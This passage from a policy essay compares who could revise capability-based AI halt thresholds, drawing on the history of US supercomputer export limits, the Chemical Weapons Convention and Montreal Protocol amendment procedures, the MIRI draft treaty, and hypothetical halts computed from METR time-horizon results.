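|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | – |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

The dates after 1996 are announcement dates. The limit stayed the same for three and a half years, then rose five times in 30 months. It grew 27-fold over the six years, doubling about every 15 months on average.

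Leaving the limit at 7,000 MTOPS would have become absurd by 2004, when most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000. But a computer is just as useful to an army after shops start selling it. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a machine rated at 958 MTOPS, and by 2002 a company needed no licence to sell a civilian buyer in China a computer with almost 200 times that rating.

### The waiting period

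Congress intervened with the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997. By then, Russia had reportedly evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons centre. Under the Act, an exporter that wanted to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country had to notify the Commerce Department, which had 24 hours to tell the departments of Defense, Energy and State and the arms control agency. The sale could go ahead without a licence unless any of them objected in writing within ten days. Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* reproduces the relevant sections of the Act as later amended.

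The President could set a new level in place of 2,000, but originally had to wait six months after sending Congress a report justifying it. The report had to cover whether other countries already sold such computers, every significant military use for them, and how those uses would affect national security. Congress had no vote on the new level under this procedure, and to stop it would have had to pass a law before the six months ran out.

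The Clinton administration soon began to follow each waiting period by announcing another increase. In July 1999 it gave notice that it would raise the level to 6,500 MTOPS. On February 1, 2000, after the six months had passed, it announced that the next level would be 12,500. That level took effect on August 14, and on August 30 the administration announced an increase to 28,000.

The wait applied only to the level at which exporters had to notify the government. The President could immediately raise the separate level above which a licence was automatically required. The President did this in August 2000, raising it to 28,000 MTOPS, while the notification level stayed at 12,500 until the following February. During those months, the seller of a 20,000-MTOPS computer no longer automatically needed a licence but still had to give the agencies ten days to object. The drafters of a halt rule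 could leave a similar gap if they imposed a wait on changes to the threshold but not on changes to the tasks or the scoring.

In October 2000, Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days for any level the President submitted from then on. The next increase was the largest in the table. The following increase, to 190,000 MTOPS, took effect on March 5, 2002, about two months after it was announced.

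The shorter wait also left less time for anyone to check the President's reasons. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) came out almost three months before the new notification level took effect and found that the July 1999 report had not fully addressed what the act required. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) came out five months after the limit rose to 190,000 and called for a more thorough analysis of that increase. Congress could have used the first finding to intervene in time but did not, and the second could only influence later changes.

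### Why the measure outlived its critics

By December 2000, GAO had concluded that the measure itself was out of date. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people could link ordinary, uncontrolled computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit for a single machine. MTOPS also depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly a computer moved data. An expert meeting in 1997 had already found that real systems' performance could differ from their calculated ratings by a factor of two. Raising the limit could not prevent clustering or make the ratings more accurate.

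According to the same audit, officials set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS because computer companies told them that eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 would be widely available by early 2001. The President's August 2000 report discussed only 22 of the 172 known military uses for computers at or below 28,000 MTOPS. Forty-seven of the 172 had run on machines rated between 20,000 and 28,000, the range that the limit had just opened to civilian buyers. In 2002, the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS matched the rating of a popular server with 32 Intel Itanium chips.

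There was a reasonable case for raising American export limits on computers to match what foreign companies sold. If a foreign company will sell the same computer, an American limit loses a sale without keeping the computer from any army. But a halt trigger revised the same way would rise whenever rivals caught up, since developers could always point out that similar models already existed. The drafters would have to decide whether they want to prevent a dangerous capability from appearing at all or only to slow its spread.

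The government took years to replace MTOPS. In 1995, a study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments judged it a poor basis for export controls. When GAO recommended an expert panel in 2000, the two departments said they were already studying the question but gave GAO no documents to show it. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls for lack of a meaningful standard, but the 1998 act required him to keep them. The House of Representatives voted down a repeal in 2003, by 217 votes to 207. The act required a report whenever the President changed the threshold, but did not require a review of whether MTOPS was still a useful measure.

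GAO's later notes on its recommendation say that a panel from government and industry eventually worked on a replacement. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinates export controls, adopted a new formula in December 2005. The United States put it into effect on April 24, 2006, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The measure is called adjusted peak performance:

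APP = 0.9 × V + 0.3 × N

V is the peak speed of a computer's vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and N is the peak speed of its other processors. Both are measured in trillions of high-precision calculations per second, and the result is in weighted teraflops (WT). The government considered vector machines more valuable for national security work, so it gave their speed three times the weight. A vector machine with a peak speed of 2 teraflops scores 1.8 WT, over the new limit of 0.75. A cluster of ordinary processors with the same peak speed scores 0.6 and needs no licence.

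Officials converted some minor limits from the old measure to the new one by finding a chip that sat at the old limit, calculating its new score and rounding up. An old limit of 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386, became 0.00001 WT. The same single-anchor method could convert a halt line from one of METR's suites to another. However, officials loosened the main limit rather than preserving its level, in the same document that introduced the new measure. They chose 0.75 WT partly because clusters in China had already reached that performance, and they said openly that the change would free less powerful machines from control.

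The 1998 act had allowed the President to set a new level of "composite theoretical performance", the quantity that MTOPS measured. McLoughlin and Fergusson thought that a different formula might need congressional approval. The administration instead used the ordinary notice procedure, submitting a report on February 3, 2006 and issuing a rule 80 days later. In June, two months after the rule took effect, GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the February report, too, had not fully covered the three required subjects.

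The new limit then became outdated, as the old one had. In December 2009 the Wassenaar members agreed to raise it, and the President's report on the change reached Congress in February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. By then 14 months had passed since the agreement, and no waiting period had begun.

### A tenfold change between reviews

The gap between reviews matters more when a technology improves quickly. If a quantity doubles every d months, then over a gap of T months it grows by

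growth = 2^(T/d)

METR's time horizons double about every 3.6 months, so they grow about tenfold in a year (3.33 doublings, and 2^3.33 ≈ 10). The next table compares this pace with that of the computer limits, which double every 15 months.

| Gap | Growth at a 15-month doubling | Growth at a 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 1.3 times | 3.2 times |
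| 12 months | 1.7 times | 10 times |
| 19 months | 2.4 times | 39 times |

Suppose a yearly review finds that the best model has a time horizon of 20 hours. By the next review, the best model would have a horizon of about 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. The reviser would therefore have to approve tasks long enough to test models until the next review. Timing people on tasks that long would be impractical, so the reviser would almost certainly rely on estimated times.

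The body that revises a time-horizon rule would have to meet about every three months to keep the change between reviews as small as it would have been under a yearly review of the computer limits. Few legislatures could keep up with that schedule, though a technical body might. The law could instead tie reviews to a measurement, for example by requiring a review whenever the longest time horizon doubles.

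California's definition becomes outdated more slowly than these figures suggest, because it is based on computation. Epoch AI estimates that training computation has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so training runs might be four times larger at each yearly review, rather than ten times. Growth in time horizons may also slow. But 19 months would still be a long time between the end of public comment and a new Californian definition, since at the same rate computation would grow almost tenfold in that period.

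### Choosing the date before the case

The best argument for a fixed schedule is that it prevents people who know whom a change will help from choosing when it takes effect. If Anthropic's policy had contained a 60-day wait like the one in the export law, the July 2026 rewrite of its automated research threshold would not have applied until early September, and the company would have had to judge itself in July by the April wording. A schedule also lets developers plan a training run knowing which rule will apply to it.

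A waiting period also delays useful repairs. If evaluators find that a fifth of the tasks are broken, a 60-day wait keeps the wrong scores in use while time horizons grow by about half. Drafters could apply the wait only to changes that make a halt less likely and let stricter ones take effect at once. This works well for a change to the threshold alone, but it is harder to apply to a new test suite, which can move some models closer to the threshold and others further away, as METR's did in January 2026.

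Lobbyists also know when a scheduled review will happen. Developers have the most to gain from a higher threshold and can afford to prepare for every review, while critics may only get attention after an incident. The computer industry had a further advantage because officials relied on its forecasts to set the limits. A schedule can at least make the lobbying visible. California's Department of Technology asks for comments through a public form and says it may publish them all with the senders' names, which would be hard to arrange for an emergency revision.

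The reviewer's control over the agenda is harder to fix. The Californian department has to consider only three definitions, so a report that left out shutdown powers or tests of dangerous capabilities would still satisfy the clause. In the export case, Defense Department officials chose to cover three of ten categories of military use, saying they lacked the resources for their own study. Congress had tried to prevent such omissions by listing what each report must contain. GAO found the reports incomplete in 1999, 2000, 2002 and 2006, but the new levels took effect anyway, because the act started the waiting period when the President submitted a report, even an incomplete one. A halt rule could start the waiting period only after an outside auditor confirms that the report contains the required analysis, although the auditor could then delay a revision by withholding that confirmation.

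## Revising the tests under an international agreement

A halt rule that binds several countries would need a treaty, and treaties are usually harder to change than laws or company policies. Each country normally has to ratify, or formally accept, an amendment, often after a vote in its parliament. Negotiators therefore put the details they expect to change, such as lists of substances, in annexes, and include a quicker procedure for revising them in the main text. Countries ratify this procedure along with the treaty, so they accept some changes before anyone has proposed them.

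Two treaties have used such procedures for decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a technical change pass if no member country objects, and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, lets a majority impose stricter limits on all members.

### Silence as consent: the Chemical Weapons Convention

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes ordinary amendments very difficult. A third of the members must support holding a special conference, where a majority of all members must vote in favour and none against. Every country that voted in favour must then ratify the amendment before it takes effect for anyone. With the 193 members of 2019, an amendment needs at least 97 votes and 97 ratifications, and one hostile government or slow parliament can stop it.

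Changes to the annexes can follow a quicker procedure if they concern only administrative or technical matters, and changes to the list of chemicals always follow it. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, has 60 days to evaluate a proposal. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council must make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If the Council recommends the change, it passes unless a member country objects within another 90 days, and it normally takes effect 180 days after the OPCW announces the approval. An undisputed change therefore takes about a year.

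An objection sends the proposal to the next conference of all members, which can still adopt it by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. The drafters excluded some provisions from the quick route, including the rules for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites.

#### The 2019 additions to Schedule 1

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a novichok, a nerve agent. A second exposure that June killed Dawn Sturgess. The agent was not on Schedule 1, the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of the most dangerous chemicals.

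On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of novichoks to Schedule 1(A). According to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the evaluation followed on 14 December (day 59) and the Council's recommendation on 14 January 2019 (day 90), both just within their deadlines.

Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, dissociated itself from the Council's decision. McLeish writes in *Use of novichok agents* that no Council member had done this before. Russia complained that OPCW staff had ignored more than 300 pages it had sent them on several hundred compounds. It had also made its own proposal in November, with five groups of chemicals.

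The Arms Control Association reported that OPCW staff found that four of the five chemical groups Russia proposed met the guidelines for Schedule 1 but that the fifth might not, and that Russia refused to drop it. Britain's representative, Nicola Stewart, accepted the first two groups but warned that their narrow wording could create loopholes (*Statement by Nicola Stewart*, 2019). On 25 February the Council declined to recommend Russia's proposal.

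On 9 April, five days before the deadline, Russia objected to the Western proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's proposal. Sanders-Zakre's *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC* dates Russia's objection to 10 April and reports that Moscow called the Western proposal "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view". Russia also suggested that the members consider the two proposals as a package.

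After talks with the three Western countries, Russia dropped its fifth group on 24 September, according to the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). On 27 November the conference adopted both proposals by consensus, the first changes to Schedule 1 since the convention took effect in 1997. The changes came into force on 7 June 2020, exactly 600 days after the Western proposal. Without an objection, the two families would have joined the list around October 2019, so the dispute delayed them by about eight months.

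Russia probably couldn't have stopped the Western proposal at the conference. McLeish recounts in *Chemical arms control and disarmament* that two days after the consensus, the conference passed a budget by 106 votes to 19 over Russian and Chinese opposition. But the objection gave Russia time to get most of its own list adopted, including one group that Britain called entirely unrelated to the Salisbury agent.

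#### What the delay left uncovered

The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention identify chemicals for declaration and inspection. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) repeats the convention's statement that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Global Affairs Canada's *Canada alarmed by Russia’s objection to banning Novichoks under Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) is therefore slightly misleading when it describes Schedule 1 as part of a list of banned chemicals. The convention already banned using any toxic chemical as a weapon, so novichok weapons were illegal throughout the 600 days.

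An AI treaty could use the same division. The main text would forbid training a model with a stated dangerous ability, and an annex would list the tests that trigger inspections. If the tests went out of date, inspections would be triggered less reliably, but the prohibition would still apply. Under a pure halt trigger, nothing else would stop the work if the tests were outdated. However, somebody would have to judge whether a model had the forbidden ability when no listed test detected it, and drafters want an automatic trigger largely to avoid such judgements.

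### Majority rule: the Montreal Protocol

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits how much of certain gases each country may produce and consume. Its members can "adjust" the limits on gases already listed, based on regular scientific assessments. The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that considers it. Members must try to reach consensus, but if they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.

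An adjustment binds all members, normally from six months after they receive formal notice of it. A country can therefore come under a stricter limit that its government voted against and its parliament never considered.

Members have used this power to make large changes. Under the 1987 text, consumption of the main CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, was to fall to half the 1986 level. Adjustments lowered this limit to zero for developed countries from 1996, except for essential uses. An adjustment can also change just one number. The Montreal Protocol's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaced "Three point one" with "Two point eight" in the formula that limits HCFCs, a group of substitutes for CFCs.

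Adding a gas to the list requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. At a 1992 meeting in Copenhagen, members adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* notes that the adjustments bound every member, and they took effect the following September. The amendment, which added new substances, bound only the members that ratified it. Ratification can take years. Members agreed in Kigali in 2016 to add HFCs, which replaced the earlier gases but warm the climate, and the United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022.

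Under this model, changing the threshold on an existing test of software skills would be an adjustment, while adding a test of laboratory biology would need an amendment. This would protect countries from having to stop over a danger they had never agreed to regulate. But it could leave a new danger uncovered for six years in a country with some of the leading companies.

#### Conversion factors and voting weights

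The protocol's members can also adjust the factors that convert tonnes of each gas into a common measure of damage to the ozone layer. Suppose a country once produced 1,000 tonnes of a gas with a factor of 1, and its limit is half that, or 500 units. It now produces 300 tonnes of that gas and 380 tonnes of another in the same group with a factor of 0.5, which totals 490 units. If members raise the second factor to 0.6, the total becomes 528, and the country exceeds its limit without producing any more gas.

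A change in scoring can do the same to a model near a halt threshold. A halt treaty could copy the protocol's safeguard by requiring the same notice and vote for a new factor as for a new limit.

Originally, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of all consumption, so a few large consumers could together block an adjustment. An amendment, published by UNEP (the UN's environment programme), replaced that condition with the two separate majorities. If an AI treaty weighted votes by computing power, the United States and China could probably block any change together, and perhaps either could alone.

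#### Making loosening harder

The adjustment procedure doesn't require limits to go down, so members could in principle loosen a limit with the same kind of vote they used to tighten it. Any country may also adopt stricter measures for itself without asking the others.

The original text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* did treat tightening and loosening differently in one place. The 50% cut in CFCs would apply automatically unless two-thirds of the members voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Supporters of the cut therefore needed only enough votes to block that majority.

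A treaty could lower a compute ceiling automatically. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same ability to a third each year, the treaty could divide the ceiling by three every year unless a large majority voted to stop the reduction. A test suite is harder to update automatically because nobody can write in 2026 the tasks that evaluators will need in 2029.

### The MIRI draft: a veto for two countries

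The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, thinks that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty by MIRI's governance team. The draft is intended first for the United States and China, with other countries joining later.

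The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. It also bans more than 10²³ operations of further training on models that existed before the treaty. Runs above 10²² operations need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they think nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

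Capability tests affect the limits indirectly, through a technical body that would test new models and use the results to update the thresholds. The body could also pause a training run if monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". No score is required for this, so the halt would depend on judgement.

The technical body could change the thresholds, but any member of an Executive Council could veto its decisions. The Council's only initial members would be the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that most definitions and methods could change in this way, while fundamental changes would need an amendment that all Council members approve. A conference would review the agreement every three years. Other signatories would have no vote on the thresholds, although the Council could invite some of them to its discussions.

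The technical body's director-general can change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. This emergency change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, whereas an ordinary change stands if the Council does nothing. The technical body might get around the 30-day limit by proposing the same figure through the ordinary route during that period.

The draft applies the same veto to raising and lowering thresholds, and only the emergency power clearly favours tightening. In practice, loosening would be easier because the limits can loosen without anyone deciding to change them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. If that trend continued and China or the United States vetoed every update for three years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would then produce abilities that had required 2.7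 × 10²⁵ operations at the start.

To slow this drift, the draft restricts research into better training methods and limits monitored runs to techniques on an approved list. But the technical body can revise that list too, subject to the same vetoes. It can also exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology, from the 10²⁴ limit. Either power could let a more capable model through without a change to the threshold.

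Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the proposal under the same title in conference proceedings in July 2026. They still thought it would be sufficient if countries adopted it immediately, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it.

### The Pause Button: quick revision without a voting rule

Al Ramiah and colleagues say much less about who would revise the computation ceiling behind their "pause button". They want regulators, advised by an expert panel, to be able to change it quickly, and they cite the European Commission's power to amend the AI Act's threshold as an example. A worldwide scheme would have no equivalent of the Commission unless countries created one, and the paper proposes no voting rule for such a body.

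Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁵ operations, and a new model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ performs as well on a broad set of tests as the best earlier model trained at the ceiling. The panel would lower the ceiling to 4 × 10²⁴ or lower, because Al Ramiah and colleagues want a substantial safety margin to allow for imprecise tests. If the new method saved only half the computation on a different set of tests, using those tests would put the ceiling at 5 × 10²⁴ before the margin.

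This procedure only lowers the ceiling. The paper doesn't explain how regulators would raise it if a danger turned out to be smaller than they had feared, or whether raising it would take more evidence than lowering it. The procedure also gives a country a reason to hide an efficient new training method, since revealing the method would lower the ceiling for everyone, including the country's own companies.

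| Procedure | Who decides | Can one country block it? | Loosening compared with tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, change to the list | Council recommends, and all members vote if one objects | No, but it can cause a delay | Same procedure |
| Montreal Protocol, adjustment | Two-thirds of those voting, with majorities of developing and other countries | No | Same vote, though any country may be stricter on its own |
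| Montreal Protocol, new or removed gas | Two-thirds vote, then ratification | No, but it can stay out | Both need ratification |
| MIRI draft, ordinary change | Technical body | Yes, if it is the United States or China | Same veto, but a fixed threshold loosens as algorithms improve |
| MIRI draft, emergency change | Director-general, for 30 days | The United States or China can end it after 30 days | Favours tightening |
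| Pause Button | Regulators advised by experts | Not specified | Describes only tightening |

### How far chemicals and gases resemble AI

Slow revision does more harm with AI tests than with the chemical list, because AI models improve during the delay, while a novichok was no more poisonous in 2020 than in 2018. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about tenfold during an undisputed change to the chemical list and more than 40-fold during the 600 days of the novichok dispute. An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol takes at least a year from proposal to effect, long enough for tenfold growth. A halt already in force would slow this growth, so the problem is worst for a treaty that lets training continue until a model reaches the threshold.

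A list of chemicals can cover substances nobody has made yet. The novichok entries in the Chemical Weapons Convention describe whole families, so a slightly altered molecule will often already be on the list. Treaty drafters could similarly define a family of tests, such as software tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and let evaluators write new tasks within it. A laboratory can establish whether a molecule belongs to a listed family, but it would be harder to establish whether a task does, because the length of such a long task is usually an estimate.

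#### Who has the expertise

The OPCW's staff knew enough to tell Russia that its fifth group might not belong on Schedule 1. An AI treaty's technical body might struggle to give such independent advice. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Most of the companies they counted are American or Chinese, so the body would probably have to recruit its testers from the companies it was meant to limit.

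Those companies may also know best how to draw out a model's full ability. A government could send testers to the technical body while its companies withheld their best elicitation methods, which would make the scores too low and the halt too late. Its experts could also report a hard task as faulty, and few people elsewhere could contradict them. *New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes spreading the work across an international network of AI safety institutes with the authority to pause development. That would help only if institutes outside the leading countries had enough skill and access to repeat the tests.

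Secrecy makes outside checks even harder. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would give everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments and, by default, keep the details of its model tests secret from everyone else. There is good reason for this, since a detailed report on a dangerous model could help someone build another. But other countries would have to accept a revised threshold without seeing most of the evidence for it.

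#### Losing a vote and leaving

Majority voting needs more than two voters, so the Council cannot use it while its only members are the United States and China. A change would require the approval of both countries or of just one, and neither would accept a rule that let the other decide alone. Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful countries might join the Council, but each new member would also have a veto.

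Countries that make their own AI chips could also ignore a revision. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses an agreement that would require large clusters of chips to have built-in devices that enforce its rules. The size limit for clusters without the devices could rise or fall as countries learned more. The paper acknowledges that nothing would physically stop a chip-making country from leaving out the devices, so countries would have to keep renegotiating the limit and reach some form of consensus.

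A country that loses a vote can also withdraw. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, as perhaps the closest existing parallel. START let either side leave with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the other members could act to prevent the departing country from keeping the means to build superintelligence.

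Countries would be more tempted to leave an AI treaty than to leave the Montreal Protocol, which restricts trade with non-members. A country with leading AI companies could leave and resume training while its rivals were still bound by the halt. If the other members tightened the threshold against its wishes, the new threshold might bind it only until its notice of withdrawal took effect.

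## The same halt rule under different revisers

The companies, officials and treaty bodies described so far revise different rules, so it is easier to see how much the choice of reviser matters by itself if they all revise the same one. Suppose that from March 2025, when METR published its original suite (TH1), each company had to stop training more capable models once METR's central estimate of the 50% time horizon for any of that company's models reached 180 minutes. METR released the revised suite, TH1.1, on 29 January 2026. The date each company has to stop depends on who decides whether the rule switches to the new suite.

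The comparison below uses only figures METR published, dated by when they appeared. It assumes that companies released the same models they actually did, although a halt would have prevented some of those releases.

### Five revisers

If the rule permanently names TH1, Anthropic stops on 19 December 2025, when METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its results at 289 minutes. This outcome is hard to dispute, because the same tasks gave 270 minutes in METR's newer software, and subtracting another 20%, the largest effect of METR's March 2026 scoring correction, would still leave 216. OpenAI narrowly avoids a halt. METR first estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes in November, and its January table lists the same model at 173 on the old suite.

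METR then stopped publishing TH1 figures for new models. Its figure of about six and a half hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 comes from TH1.1 alone. Dividing by 1.55, the ratio between GPT-5's two horizons, gives about 254 minutes, so GPT-5.2 would almost certainly have crossed the line on TH1 too. The result for Google's Gemini 3 Pro is less clear, because its 237 minutes on TH1.1 could mean 153 or 214 on TH1, depending on whether the ratio comes from GPT-5 or Opus 4.5. A frozen rule can't stop either company until somebody runs the old suite on these models, so a decision not to fund those runs lets both companies continue.

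If the rule had automatically followed METR's latest version, OpenAI would have had to stop on 29 January, when the new suite put GPT-5 at 214 minutes. Google would have had to stop on 3 February, when METR published its first figure for Gemini 3 Pro. The March correction might have brought GPT-5 back below the threshold, but OpenAI would still have had to stop, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was at 237 minutes by then and a 20% cut would leave it at 190, still above the threshold. METR would have halted two leading companies within a week by publishing routine updates. The change would have been easy to notice, since METR showed the old and new figures together. But outsiders couldn't have judged whether the new tasks were a fair choice, because only about 15% of the suite is public, according to METR.

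Legal scholars have argued for years about a milder version of this problem. American agencies often turn standards written by private bodies into law, a practice that The Regulatory Review's *Introducing Incorporation by Reference* presents as collaboration between public and private actors. Critics object that people can't easily read the rules that bind them. Strauss, in *Private Standards Organizations and Public Law*, gives the example of an employer who has to buy a standard to find out which colours the law requires on workplace caution signs. Mendelson (2015) describes a standard that was missing from its publisher's own reading room. A company bound by METR's private tasks couldn't even buy them. The tasks are private for a good reason, since leaked tasks soon stop measuring ability, but a halt rule could at least let a regulator read them.

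If a panel reviews the test suite once a year, its meeting date can affect when a halt happens. A panel that met every 1 March could have adopted TH1.1 in 2026 and stopped OpenAI and Google that day, two days before METR corrected its scoring. A panel that met every 1 January would have met four weeks before TH1.1 came out, and by its next meeting METR would have moved on to the harder suite that Kinniment and colleagues used in November. METR could shift a halt by most of a year by publishing a few weeks earlier or later, and outsiders who saw the panel's decision would probably not suspect the timing. For certification standards for AI agents, *Delegation Rights* (2026) recommends adding reviews triggered by events such as large failures or newly found vulnerabilities. A halt rule could treat a new version of its test suite as such an event.

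A public authority subject to a veto would be slower to revise the suite. On the timetable for the EU's delegated acts, if an authority had adopted TH1.1 on the day it came out, the new suite would not have taken effect until 29 April 2026, or 29 July if legislators asked for more time. An American agency would also face delays. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that criteria for certifying AI models would probably count as substantive rules, which an agency must first publish for comment, and that they can't be arbitrary. A company that had to stop at 214 minutes could argue that the rule was arbitrary and quote one of the main time-horizon researchers, who wrote for METR a week before the new suite appeared that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

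Such delays are long compared with the effect of the revision. At the TH1.1 growth rate, the difference between 138 and 214 minutes equals about 83 days of progress, so an authority that took six months to adopt the better suite would lose more time than the suite gained.

A developer that revises its own trigger has the widest choice. OpenAI could have stayed with TH1, on which none of its models' published estimates reached 180 minutes. Anthropic was above 180 minutes on both suites, but it could have switched to the lower bound of METR's interval, which for Opus 4.5 was 110 minutes on TH1 and 170 on TH1.1, or required an 80% success rate, which gave 27 and 42 minutes. A statistician could defend either change. A cautious company could just as well have used the upper bound, and OpenAI would then have halted over GPT-5, whose upper bound on TH1 was 281 minutes.

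Outsiders would know only what the company told them, and might learn of a change late, as they did when Anthropic replaced the test tasks in its first safety policy. Hiring an outside evaluator doesn't fully solve this. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which drew on sensitive information.

| Reviser | Anthropic stops | OpenAI stops | Google stops | Who could have changed this | Would outsiders notice? |
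|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (frozen at TH1) | 19 December 2025 | Not on published figures | Not on published figures | The drafters, and whoever pays for further runs of TH1 | They might not notice that nobody had tested a model |
| METR, automatically | 19 December 2025 | 29 January 2026 | 3 February 2026 | METR | Yes, but they couldn't check most of the tasks |
| Panel, every 1 March | 19 December 2025 | 1 March 2026 | 1 March 2026 | The panel, or METR through its timing | Yes, except for the timing |
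| Authority subject to veto | 19 December 2025 | 29 April to 29 July 2026 at the earliest | 29 April to 29 July 2026 at the earliest | The authority by not acting, or legislators by objecting | Yes for a change, less so for inaction |
| Each developer | When it chooses | When it chooses | When it chooses | The developer | Only if the developer publishes its changes |

Anthropic halts on the same day under every reviser except Anthropic itself, because Opus 4.5 was so far over the threshold that the choice of test suite made no difference. The reviser matters for models close to the threshold and for companies whose models nobody has tested. METR also influences which models go untested. It says that its results aren't a complete record of the most capable models and that it may skip some releases. METR published a figure for Gemini 3 Pro more than two months after the model's release in November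 2025.

### The power in a frozen suite

Freezing a suite gives its drafters power over every later decision, including decisions about models they did not foresee. TH1 has 14 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on six of them and relied on estimates for the other eight. For as long as a frozen rule lasted, those estimates would affect who may train. The scoring mistake that METR found in 2026 would too, if the drafters had also frozen the scoring.

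Whoever can reopen the rule also has power. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had written the rule into a contract that they could change only unanimously. In January 2026, Anthropic would have had a commercial reason to support switching to TH1.1, because it would have stayed halted either way and the switch would have stopped both its rivals. OpenAI could have gone on training by refusing to sign the change.

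The right to propose a change can matter more than a vote on it, because the proposer decides what the others choose between. Political scientists call this agenda control. Suppose leaked tasks and better tools have inflated scores so much that a frozen 180-minute line now stops models whose true horizon is only 60 minutes. A committee thinks the right line is a true horizon of 240 minutes, and its members prefer whichever option is closer to that. One official has the sole right to propose a new line, and the committee must accept the proposal or keep the old line. Since the old line now stops models 180 minutes too early, the committee will accept a new line that is less than 180 minutes too late, so an official who wants a loose rule can get a line at a true horizon of 419 minutes.

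If regular repairs had kept the line at a true horizon of 200 minutes, the committee would have rejected anything above 280. So whoever can propose a replacement gains power as the frozen suite decays. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends thresholds that are "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification", and frequent updates also make it easier for a committee to turn down a bad one. Allowing the committee to amend proposals would also help. The European Parliament can't amend a delegated act, so the Commission has some of the official's advantage.

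### Changes that may only tighten the rule

A drafter who expects companies to press for weaker tests could allow only changes that make a halt more likely. That rule would have blocked METR's March correction because the correction lowered recent models' horizons, and an acknowledged error would have kept triggering halts.

Other corrections would probably run into the same problem. METR tried many reasonable variations in its calculations, and most of them lowered its recent estimates. ErnestScribbler's adjustment for failed human attempts raises horizons by at least 28%. Suppose this adjustment and a 20% cut are both correct for GPT-5. Together they raise its horizon only from 214 minutes to 219. Under a tighten-only rule, revisers could make the increase but not the cut, leaving GPT-5 at 274 minutes. Each later pair of corrections would push the rule further from what the drafters intended,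 even if every reviser acted honestly.

It can also be unclear whether a new suite tightens the rule. TH1.1, for example, raised GPT-5's horizon but lowered GPT-4's. Drafters could decide by comparing only the models that METR had tested on both suites and whose old horizons were within a factor of two of the halt line. In METR's January table, these are o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. All three horizons rose, so the January revision would count as tightening.

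A tighten-only rule cannot be loosened if a danger turns out to be smaller than people feared. If changes are permanent, people may also oppose a stricter test that they would have accepted as an experiment. It seems better to allow loosening but make it harder than tightening, for example by requiring a larger majority, and to exempt corrections of errors that an independent statistician has confirmed.

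### Running the old and new suites together

Evaluators could run both suites for several months before retiring the old one. This would have closed the gap in the frozen design, where nobody tested GPT-5.2 on TH1. It would also have made a slow approval procedure less harmful, because OpenAI would probably have crossed the old line while legislators were still considering the new suite.

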